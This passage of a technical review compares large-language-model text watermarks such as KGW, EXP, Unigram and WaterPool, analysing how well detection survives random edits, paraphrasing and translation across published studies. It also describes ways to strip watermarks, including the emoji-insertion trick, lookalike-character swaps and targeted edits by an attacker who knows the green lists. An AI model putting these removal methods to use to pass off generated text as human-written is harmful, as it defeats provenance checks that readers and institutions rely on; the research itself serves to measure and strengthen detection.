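Under KGW, a step can have zero to four green options. The boosted chance of a green token is 0%, 71%, 88%, 96% or 100%, respectively, and the average weighted by how often each case occurs is 81%. The text has 162 green tokens on average, compared with 100 by chance, and the standard deviation is 7.1, so the expected z-score is 8.8.

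Under EXP, a token chosen from four equally likely options scores 2.08 on average, by the harmonic-number formula. Over 200 tokens, the expected total is 417. Unwatermarked text has an expected total of 200 with a standard deviation of 14.1, so the watermarked total is 15.3 standard deviations higher, a z-score of 15.3. Multiplying the EXP and KGW z-scores by the surviving share gives the expected z-scores after editing.

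| Watermark | Window | Unedited | 10% replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 1 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| KGW | 4 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| EXP | 1 | 15.3 | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| EXP | 4 | 15.3 | 9.0 | 2.6 |

If both watermarks use the same window size, EXP scores higher than KGW however much of the text the editor replaces. If EXP uses a four-token window and KGW a one-token window, KGW scores higher once the editor has replaced about 17% of the text. When the model has only two equally likely options at each step, the scores before editing are closer, at 7.1 for EXP and 5.4 for KGW. With the same four-token and one-token windows, KGW then scores higher once about 9% of the text has been replaced.

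Many published comparisons rely on the MarkLLM toolkit. As released in 2024, its default window was one token for KGW and four for EXP. In this example, a researcher who kept those defaults and replaced 30% of the words would compare 4.3 for KGW with 2.6 for EXP. KGW would look sturdier only because its window is shorter.

Fernandez and colleagues compared the two watermarks on a real chat model, using the same window size for both. They took the Guanaco-7B answers described earlier, replaced each token with probability 0.3, and ran both detectors at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The table gives their results for a one-token window. Similarity measures how close in meaning the watermarked answers are to the model's unwatermarked ones.

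| Watermark | Setting | Similarity | Detected, unedited | Detected, 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP | temperature 0.8 | 0.62 | 35% | 4% |
| EXP | temperature 1.0 | 0.59 | 66% | 20% |
| EXP | temperature 1.1 | 0.55 | 77% | 36% |
| KGW | δ = 2 | 0.62 | 41% | 5% |
| KGW | δ = 3 | 0.60 | 77% | 30% |
| KGW | δ = 4 | 0.56 | 88% | 58% |

EXP no longer has the large lead it had in the worked example. After editing, it does slightly better than KGW among the settings that detect 77% of unedited answers, but KGW does much better among those with a similarity of about 0.55. A chat model rarely has four equally good options, and EXP cannot create more, whereas KGW can strengthen its watermark by raising δ. Editing also lowers detection more than a halved signal might suggest, because the threshold is so strict that many unedited answers only just passed it.

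### Edits by someone who knows the pattern

Random replacement is a mild attack. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows every green list. Their example is a 1,000-token text written under the hard rule, with half the vocabulary green, so that all 1,000 tokens are green. With a one-token window, a well-chosen replacement can be red itself and also turn the next token red. Changing 200 tokens therefore creates at most 400 red ones. The remaining 600 green tokens give

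z = 2(600 − 500) / √1000 ≈ 6.3

which is still far above the threshold of 4. An attacker who did not know the lists would turn only about 200 tokens red with the same number of changes, leaving z at about 19. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that removing the watermark from a long text means changing roughly a quarter of it or more.

That conclusion depends on the hard rule. Under the soft rule with δ = 2, about 80% of the tokens were green in the paper's tests on OPT-1.3B. A 1,000-token text would therefore start with about 800 green tokens. The same 200 changes could leave 400, fewer than expected by chance, and about 120 changes would be enough to bring z below 4.

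With a wider window, each edit changes more green lists, an effect that Kirchenbauer and colleagues call attack amplification. If the window is five tokens and γ = 0.5, changing one token reshuffles the next five green lists and adds 2.5 red tokens on average, not counting the changed token itself. They suggest a window of two or three tokens if the software hashes the whole window together. A narrower window would resist editing even better, but would make the lists easier to learn from the model's output.

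The smallest-hash method avoids most of this trade-off. Only the token with the smallest hash sets the green list, so changing another token usually doesn't affect the list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that changing one of the h preceding tokens alters the list with probability 1/h, so an edit spoils one later token on average, however wide the window is. This omits cases where the new token itself has the smallest hash. With those included, the probability is 2/(h + 1), and an edit spoils an average of 1.6 later tokens with a window of four and always fewer than two. After random replacement of 30% of the tokens, a four-token window with this method would keep about 41% of the signal, compared with 17% when the software hashes the four tokens together and 49% with a one-token window.

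A user can also plan the edit in the prompt, before the model writes anything. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a trick that Goodside demonstrated on ChatGPT in December 2022. The user asks the chatbot to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. The text reads normally, but the token before each word is no longer the one that determined its green list, so the watermark is lost even with a one-token window. The same trick would work on Aaronson's version of EXP.

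Small changes to spelling or layout can have a similar effect. Replacing a line break with a space may change how the tokenizer splits the next word, and swapping a letter for a lookalike from another alphabet changes the token in a way readers cannot see. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend cleaning up the text before the detector computes any hashes. They expect careful cleaning to make surface changes a minor threat, and they expect that misspelling many words would spoil the text anyway.

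*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) tested how replacing a few tokens affects EXP detection. The researchers generated 400-token texts with OPT-1.3B at a temperature of 0.3 and ran the detector at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 87.8% of the unedited texts, 64.7% after a random 5% of the tokens were replaced with synonyms, and 30.2% after the 5% with the strongest watermark signal were replaced. Only someone with the key could find those tokens, so the last figure is a worst case. The low temperature also made the watermark fragile even before any edits.

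### Recovering the key without the neighbouring words

*WaterPool* (Huang and Wan, 2025) separates how a watermark changes the model's choices from how the detector later recovers each token's key. Most of the damage from editing occurs in key recovery. A changed word loses its own signal under any scheme, but nearby words lose theirs only because the detector computes their keys from the changed word.

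Unigram avoids this by using one green list for every token in every text. Editing a word then affects only that word, so 70% of the signal survives when 30% of the tokens change. In the worked example, the expected z-score would be about 6.1. The emoji trick also fails, since a word's colour no longer depends on the token before it. However, an attacker has only one list to learn, and an unlucky list causes the false alarms described earlier.

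The gain may also be smaller than the formula suggests. Fernandez and colleagues tested KGW and EXP without a context window as well, which makes KGW equivalent to Unigram. After they replaced 30% of the tokens, KGW with δ = 4 was detectable in 39% of answers without a window, compared with 58% with a one-token window. For EXP at a temperature of 1.1, removing the window lowered the rate from 36% to 10%. This is probably because, without a window, the detector counts each distinct token only once. A second "the" or comma adds nothing, so the detector has fewer scores to work with even before anyone edits the text.

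In EXP-edit, replacing a word also removes only that word's score, and the alignment search corrects for insertions and deletions. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that detection can survive the replacement of most tokens if the text is long enough and the remaining tokens had enough uncertainty. Their proof is for the weaker watermark based on inverse transform sampling. The exponential version is harder to analyse because a single token's score has no upper limit.

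Huang and Wan argue that all these designs face a conflict between keeping the output indistinguishable from ordinary text over many responses, which requires fresh random keys each time, and detecting the watermark, which gets harder as the number of possible keys grows. EXP-edit keeps the detector's search manageable by reusing a short key sequence, but this makes its outputs resemble each other. When Huang and Wan generated 20 responses to each of about 3,000 prompts, the share of distinct two-token sequences across all responses was 38.8% without a watermark, 36.7% with KGW and 30.2% with EXP-edit.

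WaterPool draws a new key for every response and stores it in a database, next to a list of 128 numbers that summarises the response's meaning. To test a text, the detector computes the same kind of summary, finds the closest entry and runs the usual test with the key stored there. Editing some of the words barely changes the meaning, so the search still finds the right entry. In the KGW version, the same green list applies throughout a response, as in Unigram, but each response gets a new list.

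WaterPool uses the closest match in its database of summaries only to select the key, whereas in a log of past outputs a close match is itself the evidence. A human-written text will also have a closest entry, but the key stored there is unrelated to the writer's words, so the test gives a score typical of unwatermarked text.

Huang and Wan randomly added, deleted or replaced 10% of the tokens in OPT-1.3B's continuations of web text. The table shows how often each watermark was detectable before and after these changes, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They use "EXP" to mean EXP-edit, and they did not test Aaronson's version.

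| Watermark | Where the detector gets the key | Unedited | 10% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Preceding tokens | 98.4% | 88.9% |
| Unigram | One fixed key | 94.0% | 89.7% |
| EXP-edit | Search through a key sequence | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| KGW with WaterPool | Database | 98.3% | 95.3% |
| EXP-edit with WaterPool | Database | 98.4% | 96.7% |

KGW lost almost ten percentage points, and the others lost between two and four. Unigram's results also varied much more between runs, by 3.7 points compared with 0.1 for KGW. This fits with Unigram's dependence on the words a key happens to favour.

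WaterPool stores about 260 bytes per response. Huang and Wan estimate that a service producing two billion responses a month would add 520 gigabytes monthly, and their detection rates held up with 100 million unrelated entries in the database. Privacy may be the harder problem, as it is with a log of outputs, because a summary of meaning still reveals something about what the user was writing.

### Random edits in the laboratory

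The tests by Kuditipudi and colleagues show the effect of windows most directly, because they covered different amounts of editing and included KGW. OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B continued news articles, and the detectors received only 35 tokens. KGW used γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and a one-token window, its most robust setting apart from having no window. The researchers replaced, inserted or deleted a growing share of the tokens at random. After insertions they passed on only the first 35 tokens, and for deletions they generated extra text so that 35 tokens remained.

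| Type of edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement | EXP and EXP-edit about equal, both well ahead of KGW |
| Insertion | EXP-edit far ahead |
| Deletion | EXP-edit far ahead |

EXP-edit still reached a median p-value of 0.01 after 40% to 50% of the tokens had changed. The researchers call this reliable detection, but a median over 500 texts means the detector would catch about half of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. That is still a strong result for passages of two or three sentences with nearly half their words changed.

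"EXP" in these tests is the fixed-sequence version with a rigid alignment, which a single insertion or deletion disrupts. With a one-token window and half the words replaced, Aaronson's version would keep 25% of its signal, the same as KGW, while a fixed sequence keeps 50%. But Aaronson's version would recover one token after an insertion. The experiment is therefore evidence for EXP-edit over KGW, but provides little evidence about how Aaronson's version compares with either.

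The edits were also unlike those a person would make. Each new token was drawn from the whole vocabulary with equal probability, which turns the passage into gibberish long before half of it has changed. Xie and colleagues suggest a more natural simulation, in which a small watermarked model writes a draft and a larger model corrects the tokens to which it assigns low probability. They found that text watermarked with their unbiased green-list scheme needed fewer corrections than EXP text and kept its signal. Such corrections may weaken a watermark more than random edits do, because unlikely tokens carry most of EXP's signal.

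### How much editing any test can survive

All the detectors described so far score each token and add up the scores. After heavy editing, most of those scores are noise, and Li and colleagues ask whether a different test could still find the few that reflect the watermark.

They treat an edited text as a mixture. Each of its n tokens still carries the watermark with probability ε and otherwise scores like ordinary text. They write Δ for the model's uncertainty, meaning one minus the probability of its most likely token. They then let both shrink as the text gets longer:

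ε = n^(−p) and Δ = n^(−q)

A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. In a 1,000-token text, q = 0.4 means the model's most likely token has a probability of about 94%. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random in a text of that length gives a p of about 0.10 with a one-token window and 0.26 with a four-token window.

For EXP, Li and colleagues prove that a test can make both kinds of error approach zero as n grows if 2p + q is below 1, and that no test can do better than guessing if it is above 1. A test that adds up scores, such as Aaronson's, works only if p + q is below 1/2. At q = 0.4, the best test works for p below 0.3, but a sum works only for p below 0.1. At 1,000 tokens, these limits correspond to about 13% and 50% of the tokens still carrying the watermark. If p is above 1/2, fewer than about √n watermarked tokens are left, and no test works even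 when the model's next token is highly uncertain.

A rough calculation explains the limit for sums. Marking a token raises its expected score roughly in proportion to Δ, so the total score rises by about n × ε × Δ, or n^(1−p−q). The noise in a sum of n scores is about n^(1/2), so this increase exceeds the noise when 1 − p − q is greater than 1/2.

Like Lattimore's score, the better test relies on the rare, unlikely tokens that provide most of the evidence in predictable text. The keyed number R for such a token is within about Δ of 1, and the watermark adds about n^(1−p−q) tokens to this narrow range. By chance the range contains about n × Δ, or n^(1−q), tokens, and this count fluctuates by its square root, n^((1−q)/2). The added tokens now have to exceed only this much smaller noise, and 1 − p − q is greater than (1 − q)/2 exactly when 2p + q is less than 1.

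In theory, the best test needs to know the model's probabilities and the extent of the editing. Li and colleagues found a practical one that needs neither and has the same limit. Their test, Tr-GoF, computes 1 − R for every token and compares the share of these values below each cutoff r with r itself, which is the share expected by chance. It keeps the cutoff with the largest excess and ignores the few smallest values, which would otherwise make the result unstable. In one version the excess is equivalent to an ordinary z-score:

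√n × (observed share below r − r) / √(r(1 − r))

Suppose 12 tokens in a 400-token text have an R above 0.99, when 4 would be expected by chance, and the other R values are typical of unwatermarked text. The z-score at that cutoff is 4.0, but the eight extra tokens raise Aaronson's sum by only about 1.9 standard deviations. Because the test uses many cutoffs, its threshold must be higher than it would be for a single z-score. Li and colleagues set it by simulation.

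By the same argument, KGW probably cannot benefit in this way. Its detector uses only whether each token is green, so it has no narrow range of extreme values to search, and counting green tokens is already the best test available. When one token dominates, the excess of green tokens is again proportional to Δ, which gives the stricter limit p + q < 1/2. EXP should therefore be detectable on very long, heavily edited and predictable texts where KGW is not.

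A green-list scheme can reach the wider limit if its key supplies more than colours. Xie and colleagues prove this for their unbiased scheme, which also records a keyed number for every step, although they measure uncertainty by how far the green list's total probability is from 1. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) studies a new watermark, textGrain, that preserves each token's probability but leaves part of the choice truly random. Its basic version is detectable only when p + q is below 1/2, whatever test the detector uses. The paper also constructs a toy scheme that keeps just as much randomness but remains detectable where textGrain is not, so the limit comes from textGrain's design.

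These limits describe what happens as texts grow without bound, but ordinary texts are short. Xie and colleagues simulated their scheme with between 100 and 100,000 green tokens. At q = 0.4 and p = 0.1, which is on the limit for sums, the sum test's detection rate stayed near 30% as the text grew, while the rate for a test similar to Tr-GoF rose towards 100%. With a few hundred tokens, however, the sum test often did better. For an essay or an email, the choice of window probably matters more than the choice between these tests.

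## How each watermark holds up when text is paraphrased

A paraphrase usually replaces more words than the edits in the last section, but not at random. People and models both rewrite whole phrases at a time. Some sentences are entirely reworded, while names, numbers and technical terms usually stay. Clauses change places, and one long sentence may become two. The survival formula assumes scattered edits, so it doesn't predict survival well here. Survival depends on how many unbroken runs of tokens the rewrite leaves and how long they are.

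*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rewrite by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The original sentence begins "Ruiz finished game two with three RBIs" and continues "while Hanks and Diogen Ceballos each drove in two". GPT-3.5 split it into "Ruiz recorded three RBIs in Game Two" and "Meanwhile, Hanks and Diogen Ceballos each contributed two RBIs".

Most words in the new version also appear in the old one, but the only runs of consecutive words the two versions share are "three RBIs" and "Hanks and Diogen Ceballos each". If each word counts as one token, then with a one-token window the detector recovers the original keyed numbers for five of the new version's 16 words, because those five still follow the same word as before. With a four-token window, it recovers the number only for "each".

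Even those five words may carry little signal. If the name had already come up, the model was close to certain to write "Ceballos" after "Diogen", and a token carries no signal when the model has no choice about it. People keep names and set phrases when they paraphrase because there is often no other way to say them, and the model had little choice for the same reason. The share of the signal that survives a paraphrase is therefore probably smaller than the share of tokens that survive.

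The detector also gives a synonym no credit for its similar meaning, as Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) note in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*. It treats "contributed" as no closer to "drove in" than any other word.

The arrangement of the surviving tokens matters as much as how many survive. Suppose 80 of a paraphrase's 200 tokens come from the watermarked original. The table gives the share of the 200 tokens that keep their keyed numbers.

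| Arrangement of the 80 tokens | One-token window | Four-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 16% | 1% |
| 20 runs of four tokens | 30% | 0% |
| 8 runs of ten tokens | 36% | 24% |

A paraphraser that changes a word or two in every phrase leaves short runs of unchanged text, which are useless to a detector with a four-token window. A paraphraser that rewrites some sentences completely and copies parts of others leaves long runs, so the two window sizes give much closer results.

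Moving a phrase does little harm to KGW or to Aaronson's version of EXP, since only the first few tokens after each break lose their signal. EXP-edit copes better with replaced words but worse with reordering. An unchanged word keeps its signal even if both its neighbours change, but the alignment only runs forwards through the fixed key sequence. If a paraphrase swaps the two halves of a text, a single alignment can match only one of them.

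### The first tests, on KGW alone

In the first KGW paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested word replacement, which is milder than paraphrasing. In 500 texts of about 200 tokens, they blanked out one word at a time and had T5, an older Google model that fills gaps in text, supply a different word or phrase. Replacing 10% of the tokens lowered the AUC by only 0.01. Replacing 30% weakened the watermark more, but it also tripled the text's perplexity.

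This is weak evidence about paraphrasing, because scattered changes to 10% of the tokens leave most of the signal, and an AUC that starts near 1 hardly falls until much more of the signal is lost.

In their follow-up study of reliability, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase watermarked text from Llama-7B, an early Meta model, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting AUC as above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. In Kirchenbauer's study, people also rewrote watermarked passages by hand, and after strong paraphrasing the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

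According to the study, the watermark remains detectable because paraphrases tend to keep short sequences of tokens, and sometimes longer fragments, which together provide enough evidence in a long text. By KGW's z-score formula, needing 800 tokens at that false-positive rate corresponds to a green share of about 31.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance. In a short passage, that difference would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

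Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore concluded that a robustness figure means little unless the text's length is also given. The z-score grows with the square root of the length, so tripling the length would in theory raise an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.96.

An AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a true-positive rate of only about 20% at 1% FPR, if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. The study showed that a trace of KGW usually survives a paraphrase, but a provider who wanted few false alarms would still miss most paraphrased texts of 200 tokens.

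### Recent tests of both watermarks

Luan and colleagues designed VOW, a variant of KGW that lets an auditor test a text without showing it to the provider. They compared it with KGW and with the fixed-sequence watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 500 questions in language simple enough for a five-year-old, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the answers with the prompt from the reliability study. KGW again had γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, and they tested it with both a one-token window and the four-token self-hash rule.

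Both versions of KGW stayed below an AUC of 0.8, clearly worse than in the earlier study. Detection was equally poor after paraphrasing by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and no watermark in the comparison remained reliably detectable after either model's rewrite. GPT-5.6's versions of the KGW texts scored about 0.89 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, so careless rewriting does not explain the loss.

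The test is less informative about EXP. In the paper's separate quality tests, perplexity was 23.7 with the fixed-sequence watermark and 5.1 without a watermark, and accuracy on school maths problems fell from 81% to 2%. Exponential sampling should not do that kind of damage, so the software probably differed from ordinary sampling in some other way, such as its temperature setting. The paraphrase results for EXP may therefore not represent the method.

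*AliMark* contains the most detailed figures for KGW and EXP together. Li, Qu and colleagues had small models write 12 sentences at a temperature of 0.7, continuing web pages or passages from the book collection Booksum, or answering questions. They then paraphrased the text with four models. Pegasus and Parrot are small models that rewrite one sentence at a time and seldom split or merge sentences. DIPPER is a larger model built for paraphrasing and has separate settings for changes in wording and order. GPT-3.5 rewrote the whole text at once.

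Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, tested KGW and EXP-edit on three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They used DIPPER to paraphrase texts of about 500 tokens.

The table combines the two sets of results. The last two rows come from Wu and colleagues and refer to EXP-edit. The other rows come from *AliMark*.

| Model and text | Paraphraser | KGW: AUC | KGW: TPR at 1% FPR | EXP: AUC | EXP: TPR at 1% FPR |
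|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, web text | none | 1.000 | 100% | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| | Pegasus | 0.500 | 1.0% | 0.882 | 47.5% |
| | Parrot | 0.541 | 0.0% | 0.892 | 51.1% |
| | DIPPER | 0.535 | 0.6% | 0.767 | 21.0% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.465 | 0.2% | 0.646 | 6.2% |
| OPT-1.3B, Booksum | none | 1.000 | 100% | 0.992 | 49.1% |
| | Pegasus | 0.552 | 1.0% | 0.877 | 4.8% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.464 | 0.0% | 0.622 | 0.2% |
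| OPT-1.3B, answers | none | 1.000 | 100% | 0.980 | 96.4% |
| | Pegasus | 0.591 | 2.2% | 0.556 | 0.8% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.612 | 0.6% | 0.556 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, web text | none | 1.000 | 98.4% | 0.994 | 97.6% |
| | Pegasus | 0.421 | 0.6% | 0.513 | 2.0% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.466 | 0.0% | 0.504 | 0.0% |
| Three instruction-tuned models | none | 0.995 | 96.6% | 0.906 | 72.4% |
| | DIPPER | not given | 1.4% | not given | 0.9% |

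At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that flagged texts at random would catch 1% of the watermarked ones. Detection rates in most of the paraphrased rows are close to that level. The exception is EXP on OPT-1.3B's web text, where the detector still caught about half the texts after either of the two light paraphrasers and about a fifth after DIPPER.

AUC can be misleading, as the Booksum rows show. After Pegasus paraphrasing, EXP had almost the same AUC on Booksum (0.877) as on web text (0.882), but its true-positive rate was 4.8% on Booksum and 47.5% on web text. Even before paraphrasing, the detector caught only 49.1% of the Booksum texts at 1% FPR, though it caught 98.8% at 5%. A few human-written Booksum passages must have scored very high and raised the threshold. They may contain repeated phrases, which inflate the score unless the detector counts each one once.

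Wu and colleagues argue that paraphrase tests are too unstable for comparing watermarks, and they recommend random edits as a steadier measure. The p-values varied about four times as much after paraphrasing with DIPPER as after random replacement of 30% of the tokens. But when a watermark is gone, the p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so successful removal would also produce a wide spread.

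Random edits are also a poor substitute for paraphrasing, because they can show a large difference between watermarks that disappears when a model rewrites the text. With 30% of the tokens replaced, the detector caught 62% of KGW texts and 15% of EXP-edit texts. After paraphrasing with DIPPER, both rates were about 1%.

More of the signal can survive paraphrasing if it lies in the meaning of whole sentences. *AliMark* introduces a watermark for which the model drafts 64 candidates for each sentence and keeps one whose meaning matches a secret pattern of bits. On web text generated by OPT-1.3B, the detector caught 70% of texts after Pegasus paraphrased them and 36% after GPT-3.5 did, both at 1% FPR. Li, Qu and colleagues acknowledge that drafting so many candidates adds to the computation needed to generate text.

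### WaterPark and Mark My Words

In *WaterPark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ten watermarks, including KGW (which they call TGRL), Aaronson's version of EXP (GO) and the fixed-sequence watermark (RDF). These names can make it hard to see that other papers tested the same watermarks. KGW had γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, and Aaronson's version used a three-token window. They set the false-positive rate at 1% and presented most of the paraphrase results as charts.

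On OPT-1.3B, the fixed-sequence watermark and Unigram, which uses one green list throughout, held up best when DIPPER changed 20% or 40% of the wording. Liang and colleagues say this is because neither uses a context window. When DIPPER changed 60% of the wording and also reordered the text, KGW's detection rate fell sharply, while Unigram's fell only slightly.

The order changed on Llama-2-7B-chat, where the fixed-sequence watermark lost its advantage. Every watermark lost much of its detection rate, and only Aaronson's version showed what Liang and colleagues call "remarkable resilience". These results come from the same paper and software, so differences between laboratories cannot explain the reversal.

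Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 lowered detection rates much more than paraphrasing with DIPPER. For each watermark, Liang and colleagues took 100 texts that the detector had caught and asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase them at a similar length. Fewer than 30% were still detectable for every watermark. Unigram and Aaronson's version were among the best, but further rounds of paraphrasing quickly brought their detection rates below 15%. Because the detector had caught all the original texts, the rates for ordinary output would be lower still.

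Liang and colleagues partly made up for the loss by adding a classifier trained to tell watermarked text from ChatGPT's. After DIPPER changed 40% of the wording, the watermark test and the classifier together missed fewer than 7% of texts. The classifier may have learned to recognise OPT-1.3B's style, though, in which case it would be less useful against a model that writes as well as ChatGPT.

All these figures concern ordinary rewriting, and someone who has studied how a detector responds can remove a watermark more reliably.

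Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) viewed KGW more favourably in *Mark My Words*. They compared it with Aaronson's version, the fixed-sequence watermark and the scheme of Christ and colleagues on text quality, the number of tokens needed for detection and resistance to tampering. They found that KGW could mark Llama-2-7B-chat's output without a noticeable loss of quality, could be detected in fewer than 100 tokens and resisted simple changes well. They also argued that requiring a watermark to leave the model's probabilities unchanged is too strict, because schemes that shift them slightly do better overall.

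According to Liang and colleagues, the paper tested only KGW for robustness. If so, its overall preference for KGW does not show that KGW is harder to remove by paraphrasing than EXP. The finding about simple changes is also compatible with the poor results above, since simple changes leave far more of the original wording than a full rewrite does.

### Why the rankings disagree

The tests differ in so many ways that no single ranking could hold across all of them. The table lists the main settings.

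| Test | Model that wrote the text | Text length | KGW's δ | Version of EXP | Paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability study | Llama-7B | about 500 to 1,000 tokens (AUC given at 200 and 600) | 2 | none | GPT-3.5, DIPPER, people |
| Luan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | about 500 to 1,000 tokens | 2 | fixed sequence | GPT-3.5, GPT-5.6 |
| *AliMark* | OPT-1.3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 12 sentences | toolkit default | unclear | Pegasus, Parrot, DIPPER, GPT-3.5 |
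| Wu and colleagues | three instruction-tuned models | about 500 tokens | 0.5 to 2 | fixed sequence (EXP-edit) | DIPPER |
| Liang and colleagues | OPT-1.3B, Llama-2-7B-chat | not stated | 2 | Aaronson's and fixed sequence | DIPPER, GPT-3.5 |

**Window length.** Shorter windows held up better when Luan and colleagues varied only the window length of their own watermark. After GPT-5.6 rewrote the text, the gap between watermarked and unwatermarked text was clearest with a one-token window, smaller with two tokens and almost gone with four. Wu and colleagues detected Unigram, which has no window, in 59% of texts after paraphrasing with DIPPER, compared with 1.4% for KGW at the same δ. Some of the Unigram detections could be false alarms, because its one fixed list may happen to favour words the paraphraser often uses.

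Window length cannot explain why EXP did better than KGW in *AliMark*. The paper used the MarkLLM toolkit's default settings, which gave KGW the shorter window and should have helped it. If enough five-token runs survived Pegasus for EXP to reach an AUC of 0.88, at least as many two-token runs must have survived for KGW.

KGW's measured AUC of 0.50 after Pegasus paraphrasing, which means no detectable signal, is oddly low. In the earlier worked example with four equally likely options, KGW's z-score was 58% of EXP's. If the same share of both signals had survived Pegasus, KGW's AUC would be roughly 0.75. Li, Qu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their KGW figures also conflict with the reliability study, where a trace of the watermark survived a stronger paraphraser.

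A larger δ, the boost KGW gives to green-list tokens, leaves more signal after an edit, which makes the watermark easier to detect. When Wu and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens at random, raising δ from 0.5 to 2 increased KGW's detection rate from 4% to 62%. Wouters (2023) argues in *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* that the way a scheme shifts the odds has no effect on its robustness, which typically depends on how the software chooses the green list. This is true of the share of the signal that survives an edit, but detection depends on the amount that survives.

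After DIPPER, the same increase in δ made no useful difference because too little of the original wording was left. The rate stayed between 0.2% and 1.5%. A difference in δ also can't explain why KGW did worse for Luan and colleagues than in the reliability study, because both used a δ of 2 and a γ of 0.25.

In *AliMark*, switching from OPT-1.3B to Qwen3-1.7B lowered EXP's AUC after Pegasus paraphrasing from 0.88 to 0.51, with the same prompt source and settings. This is the best evidence that the choice of model affects how well EXP survives paraphrase. Newer models tend to have lower entropy, meaning they concentrate probability on fewer next tokens, which would weaken EXP's signal even before paraphrasing. Detection rates on unedited text don't reveal such a difference because they are close to 100% for both models.

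Entropy is unlikely to be the whole cause. Even on OPT-1.3B, EXP's score fell to 0.56 when the model answered questions instead of continuing web text. The model may have had less choice of wording in its answers, but Li, Qu and colleagues did not measure this or explain why EXP failed there. In *WaterPark*, changing the model had a different effect. Aaronson's version stood out on Llama 2, even though Liang and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 6.2 for Llama 2 and 12.4 for OPT on the same text, which suggests that Llama 2 makes more predictable choices.

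Luan and colleagues compare their setup with the reliability study's but also do not identify the cause of the gap. The two studies used different models and prompts, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 Turbo between the tests. Luan and colleagues also told the model to use very simple language, which could have narrowed its choice of words, though they did not test this.

Text length can explain differences between studies, but not a ranking within one study that gave both watermarks texts of similar length. It also doesn't explain the gap between Luan and colleagues and the reliability study, which used texts of comparable length. The texts of about 500 tokens that Wu and colleagues tested should have been long enough for some signal to build up if DIPPER had left any.

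EXP's AUC on OPT-1.3B's web text falls as the paraphraser gets stronger, from about 0.88 after Pegasus to 0.77 after DIPPER and 0.65 after GPT-3.5. Studies that use the same paraphraser may still not be comparable, because their instructions differ. *AliMark* instructed GPT-3.5 to avoid the original words and phrases as far as possible, which directly targets the runs of tokens that both watermarks need. Luan and colleagues asked it to rewrite the text in its own voice at about the same length, and Liang and colleagues asked only for a paraphrase of similar length.

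DIPPER's settings also vary between papers. *AliMark* used a wording setting of 60 and an order setting of 0, and applied DIPPER to one sentence at a time. *WaterPark* used wording settings of 20 and 40 in its main tests, so more of the original phrases probably survived.

*AliMark* does not make clear which version of EXP it tested. It cites Kuditipudi and colleagues, whose version uses a fixed sequence, but runs the MarkLLM toolkit, where "EXP" means Aaronson's version. The fixed sequence would make EXP's lead easier to understand, because a word could keep its signal even if the words around it changed, but it would not explain why KGW lost its signal completely. In *WaterPark*, the fixed-sequence version did better than Aaronson's on OPT-1.3B but worse on Llama 2.

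Luan and colleagues ran the fixed-sequence detector at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, but it flagged only 0.25% of unwatermarked texts. KGW's actual rates were 1.1% with the one-token window and 0.8% with self-hashing. Because the fixed-sequence detector used a stricter threshold, their true-positive rates understate how well that watermark performs relative to KGW. The AUC does not have this problem, because it covers every threshold.

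*WaterPark* lists 50 random sequences for the fixed-sequence watermark. If these are the random keys used to compute its p-values, no p-value could be lower than about 2%, so a threshold at a 1% false positive rate would have to come from the raw scores.

KGW's AUC sometimes falls well below 0.5, the score for pure guessing. On Qwen3-1.7B, for example, it was 0.42 after Pegasus. The paraphrased texts tended to score lower than the human-written ones, probably because the key made more of the human writers' common word pairs green. The same effect can push an AUC above 0.5 even when no watermark survives, so KGW's small lead over EXP on OPT-1.3B's answers, 0.59 against 0.56, is not evidence that KGW is more robust.

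Wu and colleagues combine their tests into one robustness score, in which DIPPER paraphrasing counts for only 20% and random replacement for the rest. KGW with δ = 2 scores well because it withstands random replacement, although DIPPER removed it almost completely. If the score had counted only paraphrasing, KGW and EXP-edit would have scored about the same.

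## How each watermark holds up when text is translated

Round-trip translation converts a watermarked text into another language and back, for example from English to Spanish to English. This works much like a paraphrase and often returns whole phrases unchanged. One-way translation leaves the text in the new language and replaces nearly every token.

### What survives a one-way translation

When KGW's detector is run on a German translation of a watermarked English text, it feeds German context windows into the pseudorandom function and gets green lists that the model never used. Each German token is green with probability γ, as in any unwatermarked text, so the expected z-score is zero. In Aaronson's version of EXP, the German tokens get new values of R, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average score per token falls back to 1.

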